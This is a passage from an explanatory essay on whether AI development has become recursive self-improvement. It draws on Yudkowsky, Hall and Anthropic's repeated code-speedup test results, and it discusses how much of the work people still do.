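AI development now resembles the third of the four epochs in Yudkowsky's 2002 paper, because agents write most of the code but progress still depends on people, who choose the problems. Aicore's first job in *The Plan to Singularity*, helping people write software, was similar.

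Hall's argument that self-improvement needs a community of scientists is relevant here too. The thirty thousand agents outnumber the hundred he imagined, but they are copies of the same few models. Much of the variety he thought a community needed therefore probably comes from the people who direct the agents and from rival companies.

*From Grind to Grasp* offers a stricter standard for calling the process recursive. Through a whole series of systems, each one has to help build the next, which must then need less work for an improvement of similar size or achieve a bigger improvement with the same resources. The nearest thing to such a record is a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model. The model gets code that trains a small AI and has to make the code run as fast as possible without failing any checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview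 made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

The later model is clearly much better at this kind of improvement. But each new Claude also had more human work and computing behind it, so it's impossible to tell from the record how much of the gain came from its predecessors' help. Anthropic also warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was.

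AI took on its current share of the work very late. In early 2025 Claude wrote only a few per cent of Anthropic's merged code, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an influential study from that year in which AI made software engineers less productive. By then people had already built language models that could write essays, pass examinations and hold conversations in dozens of languages. All the labour that went into those models belongs in *s*, the share of the work that people must do before the program can help. How large *s* turns out to be depends on how much work is left.
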